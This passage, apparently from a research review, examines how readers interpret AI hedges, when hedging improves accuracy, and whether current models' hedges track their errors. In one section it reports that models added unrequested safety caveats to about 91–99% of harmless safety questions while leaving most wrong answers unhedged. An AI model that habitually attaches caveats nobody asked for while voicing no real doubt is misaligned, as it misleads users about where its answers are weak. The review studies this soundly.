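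Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to read 80 answers in their own language and give the lowest and highest confidence that the AI seemed to have in each. In English the average range was 39% to 61%, so a single reader typically took a phrase to cover more than 20 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did. Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as less confident.

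The Japanese result seems to conflict with the bilingual study, in which people relied on strengtheners more in Japanese than in English. But the two studies measured different things, and a reader could take a phrase to express only moderate confidence and still rely on it. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases for each language, and the Japanese ones may also have been weaker.

Terranova and colleagues had only seven to ten usable participants per language, so these national differences are tentative. They also excluded people who failed attention checks by rating a high-certainty phrase below 40% or a low-certainty phrase above 60%. This may have removed people who sincerely read the phrases in an unusual way as well as careless ones, so the true disagreement could be wider than the results suggest.

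### What people think a hedge is for

Readers also form theories about why a model hedges. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants in their two hedging groups when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 said it did so when it couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found no answer or conflicting information. Ten said the question was inherently hard, and five thought the system was encouraging them to check. In fact, the researchers had placed the hedges at random. People evidently expect a hedge to tell them something about the particular answer, which is helpful if the model hedges on answers that are more likely to be wrong and misleading if it doesn't.

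A few participants were more cynical and suggested that the system hedged to appear human, to protect its credibility or to avoid liability. One wrote that it hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Kent had made almost the same complaint about intelligence analysts, who he thought looked for an expression that "absolves us completely of the responsibility". A reader who sees a hedge as legal cover has little reason to check the answer it comes with. The study's participants were all new to the system, and people who see the same caution on every medical answer might become more cynical.

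The wording of a hedge affected how people explained it. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw general hedges. The general group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). This fits earlier research, cited by Belem and colleagues, in which people took "I am almost certain" to be mainly about the speaker's knowledge and "I believe it is almost certain" to be mainly about chance in the world.

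The difference between "It's not clear" and "I'm not sure" matters when the answer is well established and the uncertainty is only in the model. For example, the FDA's position on spironolactone is on record. A reader who sees "It's not clear" might think the FDA has not settled the question, whereas "I'm not sure" attributes the doubt to the model.

Readers interpret explicit statements of confidence in different ways too. Before their screenshot experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American AI users, aged 16 to 29, about mock-ups of chatbot replies with confidence labels and percentages. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the reply was right. Others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or how closely the reply followed its source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't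 need to do that". Several participants switched between interpretations during their interview.

Eight interviews can't show how common each interpretation is, but the interpretations lead to different behaviour. Someone who reads "85% confident" as a 15% chance of error has good reason to check a drug dose, while someone who thinks the AI has already checked it does not.

### Does a human voice raise trust?

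A first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure" may make a language model sound like a thoughtful person. If people trust a model more because it sounds human, the hedge could be less effective as a warning.

Some evidence supports this concern. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research in which hedged claims were more persuasive in the first person ("I feel like") than from a general perspective ("It feels like"). Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on models that seemed more human.

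*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a September announcement from Penn State, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested the effect of conversational style. The 477 participants believed they were trying a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt and received false information. They found the information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational, even when it made claims as far-fetched as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A small icon warning of possible errors was not enough to counter this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information, and some of them may have been more sceptical to begin with.

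But Liao and Sundar varied the assistant's whole manner, and the word "I" is only a small part of that. They also did not test hedges, and a friendly assistant that never expresses doubt is very different from one that opens with "I'm not sure".

The direct evidence, however, does not show that first-person hedges make a system seem more human. Kim and colleagues did not find a significant difference in how human participants rated the system, with averages on a five-point scale of 3.00 for first-person hedges, 3.13 for general hedges and 3.07 for none. The first-person group also reported less desire to use the system, and one participant in that group called the system "very non-committal". In the Marvin test, personal and impersonal wording made almost no difference. "I am certain it's" scored 96% and "It is certain it's" 92%, while "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "It's not entirely clear,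 maybe it's" both scored 4%.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person may engage readers and so strengthen whatever message it carries, which would explain both sets of findings. It would make marketing recommendations more persuasive and hedges, which are warnings, more effective at making people careful. If so, "I'm certain" is the phrase most likely to cause overreliance. The Marvin test gives this idea little support, but nearly everyone in it relied on the strongest phrases, so the first person could hardly have increased reliance further.

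A questionnaire may also miss part of the effect, because people can respond to machines socially without being aware of it. The versions in the medical experiment differed only in their opening phrase, whereas commercial chatbots can be conversational throughout. A hedge from such a chatbot would have to offset the extra credibility its style gives it. An experiment would need to vary both the style and the hedge to test whether it can.

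## How closely must hedges follow errors before they help?

The hedges in the medical experiment were placed at random, but a real model could hedge its wrong answers more often than its right ones. How much more often it must do so to help users depends mainly on how often it is wrong.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share e of them wrong. It hedges a share h of its wrong answers (the hit rate) and a share f of its right ones (the false-alarm rate). Suppose also that a hedge lowers the chance that a user accepts an answer by the same amount, d, whether the answer is right or wrong.

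With only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one, and a user who rejects a right one ends up wrong. Averaged over all questions, the effects of hedging on accuracy are:

gain = e × h × d

loss = (1 − e) × f × d

The gain is larger than the loss when

h / f > (1 − e) / e

The term d cancels out, so a more forceful hedge makes the benefit or harm bigger but can't turn one into the other. In other words, more than half of the hedged answers must be wrong for hedging to help.

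If the model is wrong half the time, the right-hand side is 1, so hedging helps as long as the model hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. Random hedging would neither help nor hurt, which is roughly what happened within the hedging groups in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so hedging helps only if the model hedges wrong answers more than nine times as often as right ones.

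For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedge 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Although it hedges wrong answers at six times the rate, it hedges 60 wrong answers and 90 right ones. If each hedge lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points, users accept 12 fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right ones.

| Share of answers wrong | Ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate needed | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate if the hit rate is 60% |
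|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 26% |
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

The more accurate a model is, the more closely its hedges must follow its errors to help. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. They were about 2.2 times as likely to hedge when wrong, which is enough to help only if a model is wrong more than 31% of the time.

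Changing any of the assumptions changes this condition. For example, if accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio is ten times smaller. At a 10% error rate, it falls from 9 to 0.9. Even random hedges then help, because the user would do better to reject every answer.

The condition is harder to meet when a question has more possible answers. With four options, someone who rejects a wrong answer and picks another at random is right a third of the time, so the required ratio triples, to 3 at a 50% error rate and 27 at 10%. On an open question, such as the capital of Palau, a guess is almost never right, so rejecting the model's answer does little for accuracy unless the user then looks up the correct one.

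Users may also doubt wrong answers more readily than right ones, perhaps because something in them seems wrong. In the medical experiment, general hedges lowered acceptance by about 15 points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones. If that difference is real, the ratio needed at a 10% error rate drops from 9 to about 7.

### If the user checks instead of rejecting

A hedge may instead prompt the user to check the answer. Checking a right answer wastes some time, but the user still ends up with the right answer. If the check is reliable, it is worthwhile when

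chance of error given a hedge × loss from acting on an error > cost of checking

The chance of error given a hedge is e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × f). For a model that is wrong 10% of the time (e) and hedges 25% of its wrong answers (h) and 11% of its right ones (f), this chance is about 20%. If acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour, the expected loss from accepting a hedged answer is 12 minutes, so a ten-minute check is worth making even though these hedges fall far short of the ratio of 9.

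The hedge changes what a sensible user does only when checking an answer takes between about 5 and 12 minutes. About 9% of this model's unhedged answers are also wrong, so a user who accepts one unchecked loses about five minutes on average. Someone who can check in two minutes should therefore check every answer, hedged or not. If a check takes twenty minutes, even a hedged answer isn't worth checking. Hedges that followed errors more closely would widen the range in which they help.

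Real checks also miss some errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI systems that pass work to one another, includes a similar rule in which a check's value also depends on the share of errors it catches. A lay user's search may miss many errors. In the medical experiment, people who had no AI and nearly always searched the internet still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

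*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies users who have an easily obtained but imperfect signal of whether an answer is right, and who can accept the answer, reject it or run a reliable check. It proves that the best policy has two cut-offs. Users should accept answers that score above the higher cut-off, reject those that score below the lower one and check the rest. A single stock phrase such as "I'm not sure" can mark only one cut-off, so users have to guess whether it means "check this" or "ignore this".

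### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A model's internal confidence is one obvious guide to where hedges should go. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that confidence gets through to readers. They defined two gaps:

- The calibration gap is how much worse calibrated people's confidence in the model's answers is than the model's own internal confidence.
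- The discrimination gap is how much worse people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the model's does.

To measure calibration, the study grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. It measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

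The study's 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the other 179 read explanations that the researchers had varied by confidence and length. The wording expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"), and the explanation was long, short or omitted, leaving only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". This gave nine versions.

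The wording in the second experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate what would happen if it did, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence, for example where a participant had read "I am not sure" about a low-confidence answer.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
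| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination** (higher is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Matched wording narrowed the discrimination gap by about 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. The statistical evidence was strong for the two OpenAI models and moderate for PaLM 2. The calibration gap fell from 0.160 to 0.046 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.137 to 0.071 for PaLM 2. The calibration gap for GPT-4o mini was already small, and with matched wording people were better calibrated than the model.

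These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation. Nobody in the study used a system whose wording consistently followed its confidence. The researchers also chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which probably inflated the figures. When they averaged over all the boundaries they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.694 to 0.649, still above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

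People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence. A hedge at the top of a long, fluent answer therefore has to offset the confidence that the length adds.

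On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The break-even condition explains why. With four options, switching at random improves accuracy only if the model's answer is wrong more than 75% of the time, and the answers that people rejected were wrong 61% of the time. Random switching would have been right about 20% of the time. Participants did better than that, so they evidently knew something. They could often recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to replace it with one more likely to be right.

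### What users learn from repeated answers

A person who uses a chatbot regularly can learn how far to trust its hedges. After testing Marvin's opening phrases, Zhou and colleagues ran a 50-round game. This time participants saw Marvin's whole answer and got feedback on each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up instead. Half the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish with zero points.

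Each version of the game had 25 new participants. In the accurate version, strengtheners always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident version used strengtheners with five wrong answers, and the underconfident version used hedges with five right answers. The last 30 rounds of every version followed the accurate version's pattern.

| Version | Correct decisions, first 20 rounds | Correct decisions, last 30 rounds |
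|---|---|---|
| Overconfident at first | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident at first | 66% | 98% |

Players of the accurate version made the right decision 97% of the time overall. By the later rounds, they relied on 99% of answers with strengtheners and about 1% of those with hedges. The questions were too hard for them to get right without this wording, so these results show how much lay users can gain when hedges always match errors.

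The 86% score at the end is more informative than the low scores in the first 20 rounds. Five of the answers in those rounds were misleading, so anyone who simply followed the wording would have scored only 75%. By the end, the wording was perfectly reliable again, but players still did not fully trust it. Early overconfidence also made them rely on more of the hedged answers (9%, compared with 3% in the comparison group), although every hedged answer in their version was wrong.

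Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found similar damage when confidence was given in percentages instead of words. Their participants saw made-up questions with an AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgment. After ten ordinary rounds, one group saw five wrong answers with at least 70% confidence. In later rounds, this group bet an average of five cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with seven cents and 89% for people who saw no misleading answers. Both differences were statistically significant.

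Five right answers given with low confidence harmed trust less than early overconfidence did, but they still reduced earnings. People earned 4.2 cents per round after early underconfidence, 4.0 after early overconfidence, and 5.2 in the control group. So the full recovery from underconfidence in Zhou and colleagues' game may not be typical.

People cope much better with a consistent bias. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right in each of 50 rounds, based only on its stated confidence. When the AI was consistently overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about as high as with an AI that wasn't overconfident (86%). Participants also learned to correct for consistent underconfidence. When high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants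 never really learned this pattern.

The overconfident AI in that experiment still gave its right answers higher percentages than its wrong ones, so an ideal observer could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Users can learn to discount such percentages, just as they might learn that a friend's "definitely" means "probably". But if hedges fall equally often on right and wrong answers, experience can only teach users to ignore them.

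In all three experiments, participants also found out straight away whether each answer was right. A lay user who asks about spironolactone may find out months later or never, so learning outside the laboratory is probably much slower.

### Hedges that fall only on errors

The clearest test of hedge placement kept the hedge's wording the same and varied which answers included it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of a puzzle game. A human player who could see the target pattern described the next piece, and an AI chose from 24 pieces that the human couldn't see. Descriptions such as "the pink piece" could fit several.

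In the study, 210 people in the UK read the recorded exchanges from the human player's point of view. They decided whether to accept each placement or intervene, for instance by asking the AI to verify it. The researchers chose difficult exchanges, in which the AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. They assigned 41 to 43 people to each of five groups:

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
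|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

The researchers used the answer key, which no real model has, to hedge only the errors. Even with this perfect targeting, people accepted 34% of the wrong placements that carried a hedge, down from 59% with the description alone. That drop was statistically significant, but the drop in acceptance of right placements, from 79% to 74%, was not.

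In the group with the model's own hedges, the same words appeared whenever the model's reported uncertainty passed a fixed threshold. They marked 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, a precision of 69%. Random hedges would have been nearly as precise, because about 64% of all the placements were wrong.

| Placement | Accepted with description only | Accepted with the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
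| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Acceptance changed most on correct placements that the model had wrongly flagged, falling from 87% to 49%. But this result is based on only 13 placements, and the researchers report it without a significance test. The fall from 57% to 41% on flagged errors was not significant, nor was any other difference in acceptance between this group and the group that saw only descriptions.

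The two hedging groups differed significantly from each other. People who saw hedges only on errors accepted right placements 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 10 points for people who saw the model's own hedges. Both groups thought the AI sounded about equally unsure, so the difference came from which placements were hedged.

The model's own hedges should have helped under the break-even condition. Because 64% of placements were wrong, the hit rate needed to be only 0.57 times the false-alarm rate, and it was about 1.3 times that rate. But the hedges seem to have lowered acceptance of right placements more than twice as much as acceptance of wrong ones. A person who saw all 42 hedged placements would have accepted about five fewer wrong ones and about five fewer right ones.

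One likely reason is that these participants were not fully lay users. They knew which piece they wanted, so a precise description already let them reject many wrong placements. Since they accepted fewer wrong placements than right ones to begin with, a hedge could not lower acceptance of the wrong ones as much. People who can't judge the content accept right and wrong answers at more similar rates, so a hedge should affect both more equally, as it did with the chatbot screenshots.

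### What happens to the answers without a hedge?

A warning on some answers may also change how people treat answers without one. Alarm researchers distinguish "compliance", acting on an alarm, from "reliance", which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well. Research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly. False alarms tend to reduce compliance more than reliance, though the evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings, and others in which compliance barely changed.

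*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which tested a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, describes the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some content lead people to judge unlabelled content to be more accurate than it is. If hedges had this effect, users would become less careful about the errors that the model had failed to flag.

The medical experiment showed little sign of the implied truth effect. In the puzzle study, people who saw hedges only on errors also accepted fewer of the unhedged errors (37%, compared with 51% for those who saw only descriptions). With the model's own hedges, acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%, as the effect would predict, but a rise that small could be due to chance.

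Some extra trust in unhedged answers would be reasonable in any case. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the model leaves 850 unhedged, and 40 of those (4.7%) are wrong, about half the overall error rate of 10%.

If users who had accepted 70% of these answers now accept 90%, they accept 162 more right answers and eight more wrong ones. The extra errors cancel two-thirds of the 12 that the hedges helped them avoid. For trivia questions, the extra right answers more than make up for this, but for drug doses, the eight extra errors could easily matter more.

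## Do current models hedge where they are likely to be wrong?

If nobody asks them to hedge, current models usually don't hedge where they are likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* recorded the hedges that models wrote unprompted, which are the ones an ordinary user sees, and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers had none.

The study tested five models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba and Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia. Each model was asked 142 factual questions. Of these, 78 were general, mostly trivia with some school geography. The other 64 were specialist questions on clinical knowledge, common misconceptions and, in two cases, law. Every question also had an incomplete version that left out its subject. For instance, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was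 this chief?"

| Questions | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39.1% | 22.3% | 8.2% | 2.7 |
| Incomplete | 52.0% | 27.3% | 16.4% | 1.7 |
| All | 44% | 24.7% | 11.1% | 2.2 |

The hedges carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Overall, wrong answers were hedged 2.2 times as often as right ones, and these models were wrong often enough for that ratio to meet the break-even condition. At a 10% error rate, the same ratio would mean that about four in five hedged answers were right. Hedging rates would probably shift somewhat on easier questions, because false alarms were half as common on the complete questions as on the incomplete ones. But even the ratio of 2.7 on complete questions helps only where more than about 27% of answers are wrong.

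The problem is clearest with the incomplete questions. A model that answers one has to guess whom or what the question is about, which is itself a reason for doubt. The models sensibly asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they hedged wrong guesses only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the guesses mentioned the missing detail or the assumption behind the answer.

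The 75.3% figure probably overstates how confident the models were. The raters put answers containing "likely" or "generally" in the same middle category as plain statements, and the models had instructions to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. Gemma 4 left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, compared with 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The models added safety caveats much more often than they expressed uncertainty. The researchers asked the same models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and 91% of the answers included a safety caveat. The figure rose to 99% when the question began with a line from a patient who had just received a prescription. Models seem to use cautious wording more reliably when a topic sounds risky than when their answer is doubtful.

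### Putting numbers on words

A model may give a wrong answer without a hedge because it had no internal sign that the answer might be wrong, or because it had one but didn't express it. To distinguish these cases, researchers test whether internal confidence tracks accuracy, whether wording tracks internal confidence, and whether wording tracks accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* could test only the last, because the service that ran the models did not return their output probabilities.

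Comparing words with anything else requires a number for each phrase. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in three wordings, and readers take these to convey confidence of 30%, 70% and 95%:

| Wording | Answers | Confidence conveyed | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | 10 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| "Probably" | 20 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Plain statement | 70 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

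The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row:

ECE = (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.70 × 0.15) = 0.155

The wording is therefore off by about 16 percentage points on average.

AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, not their size. This model has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the more confident wording in 956 pairs, and the two wordings are the same in 908. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,410 / 2,100, or 0.67.

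Discrimination matters more than calibration to a lay user deciding which answers to check, and a model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. If this model opened every answer with "I'm about 70% sure", its calibration error would be zero, because 70 of its 100 answers are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and a user could not tell which 30 answers to doubt.

When a hedge is simply present or absent, AUROC has a short formula:

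AUROC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

With the rates from *Wrong with Confidence*, this gives 0.57. The paper also counts strengtheners as a separate level and reports 0.56, which is not much better than chance.

The numbers depend heavily on how researchers score the phrases. The two raters in that study at first agreed only moderately about which answers were hedged, but agreed fully after rereading the definitions and rescoring everything. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences from online workers, on a scale from 0 to 100, and trained a small program to predict how confident a sentence would sound to people. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 to 17 when GPT-5 did the scoring. But they discarded about three-quarters of the ratings, mostly because they were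 too far from the usual reading. The scores therefore reflect a consensus that readers often don't share, since they disagree a good deal about phrases of medium strength.

### Does internal confidence track accuracy?

A model's uncertainty tracks its errors to a useful degree, though how well depends on how researchers measure it. Terranova and colleagues, who also studied how speakers of seven languages read hedges, tested 23 versions of open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The probability a model gave to its chosen letter was the best-calibrated signal, followed by agreement across ten repeated samples, then hedges, and finally the model's stated confidence as a percentage. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French.

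The order changed when some of the models had to answer without a list of options. Hedges then had a calibration error of 0.490, compared with 0.537 for the average probability of the words in the answer. A word's probability partly reflects how predictable the phrasing is, so a fluent wrong answer can have a high one. Both errors are large, since 0.49 means that confidence and accuracy differed by about 49 percentage points on average. Models were sometimes underconfident too. On the multiple-choice questions, they sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence, although a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

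Overconfidence in words is an old finding: Terranova and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 was overconfident in every language tested.

Tao and colleagues compared several signals of uncertainty on newer models. Their hardest test was SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that GPT-5 mini answered correctly only about 20% of the time. They asked each question plainly, then again with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They also asked for confidence as a percentage and, for most models, measured how well repeated answers agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

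| Model | Repeated answers | Stated percentage | Wording, plain question | Wording, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Agreement between a model's repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well where the researchers measured it. When models were asked a plain question, the wording of most models' answers gave almost no indication of whether they were right. For gpt-oss-120b, for example, agreement between repeated answers scored 0.78, while the ordinary wording scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A lay user reading that model's ordinary answers would therefore have missed a usable warning that repeated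 answers could have provided.

An instruction to hedge helped every model in the table, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 0.62 to 0.82, and its calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-5 barely changed on either measure, though its wording did improve when it had more time to reason before answering. When the models were asked for a percentage instead, GPT-5 separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, while Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than chance. So a poor result with one form of expression does not rule out a good result with another.

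These AUROC figures somewhat overstate how well hedging tracks errors. Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence, so a model that often abstained on questions beyond its knowledge scored well even if it never hedged an answer it gave. This may partly explain why GPT-5 mini did so well on SimpleQA without any instruction. On NQ-Open, an easier set of questions that it answered correctly nearly 60% of the time, its AUROC was only 0.54 without the instruction and 0.60 with it.

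Most lay users do not tell a chatbot to hedge when it is uncertain, so the plain-question column applies to them unless the company behind the chatbot has added such an instruction.

### Do particular phrases stand for particular levels of confidence?

A model's hedges could be useful even if they didn't have their usual meanings. For example, a model might use "perhaps" for answers that it would repeat nine times in ten. People would misread this at first, but they could learn what the word meant if the model used it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently.

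They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets, with an instruction to answer briefly and use at most one expression of doubt per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and calculated the share of new replies that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all the model's sentences containing "I think" to find how confident it was, on average, when it used that phrase. They did the same for every other common hedging phrase and for sentences with no hedge.

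| Model | Average error, same task | Average error, different task | Spread between phrases | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The first two columns show how far off someone would be if they learned how much confidence each phrase usually stands for and used that to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. With GPT-5, they would be off by 11 percentage points on average on the same kind of question and by 26 on a different kind. For several models, including GPT-5, the same phrase stood for less confidence on tasks where the model was less accurate. "I think" therefore expressed more doubt about an obscure question than about an easy one, and a user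 who moves between topics cannot tell how much doubt is meant.

The "spread" column shows how much the confidence expressed by the phrases varied, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.08. If the model's average confidence were 90%, its phrases would typically differ from that by only about seven points, too little for readers to notice. Internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, so the small spread doesn't mean the model was equally sure of everything.

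Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one task to the next, but much of this agreement came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences with no hedge, the agreement score fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B (a score of 1 would mean an identical order). For these models, the presence of a hedge had a fairly consistent meaning across tasks, but the choice between "possibly" and "probably" added little information.

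This may matter less to lay users than it seems, because they get only a rough idea of doubt from a phrase anyway. But it is a reason not to build elaborate scales of hedges or expect users to learn what a particular model's phrases mean. Larger models used their phrases more consistently across tasks but did not separate them any better. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, the phrases became even harder to tell apart.

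The gap between how sure a sentence sounded to people and how sure the model was tended to be largest for phrases that expressed high confidence. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use confident wording automatically, whatever their internal state, while more doubtful phrases reflect real uncertainty. If so, users have better reason to take a hedge as a sign of uncertainty than to take the lack of one as a sign of confidence.

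Liu and Cohan tested no Claude models, which may partly explain why their results seem to conflict with Claude Sonnet 4's strong score in the comparison by Tao and colleagues. The two studies also measured different things. A model would earn a high AUROC if its hedges and abstentions separated right answers from wrong ones within a single set of questions. To do well in Liu and Cohan's test, it would need to use each phrase for the same level of confidence in trivia, mathematics and medicine.

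### Can a model find the right words for a number it has been given?

Perhaps models can't reliably match expressions of uncertainty to probabilities. To test this separately from the models' own confidence, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models a list of 100 probabilities, presented as the output of a separate forecasting program. They asked the models to describe the likelihood of the event on a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the uncertainty of the forecast itself on another seven-step scale from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The forecasts concerned floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights.

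The researchers scored each model on whether its stronger words went with higher numbers, and penalized it for leaving some of the words unused. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Likelihood | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |

GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on likelihood. It always picked the same word for the same forecast, and its choices differed from experts' readings of those words by only 8 percentage points on average. Most of the other models, which were mainly small, differed by 24 to 41 points. No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. They all defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", and giving them the exact figures instead of the list did not help.

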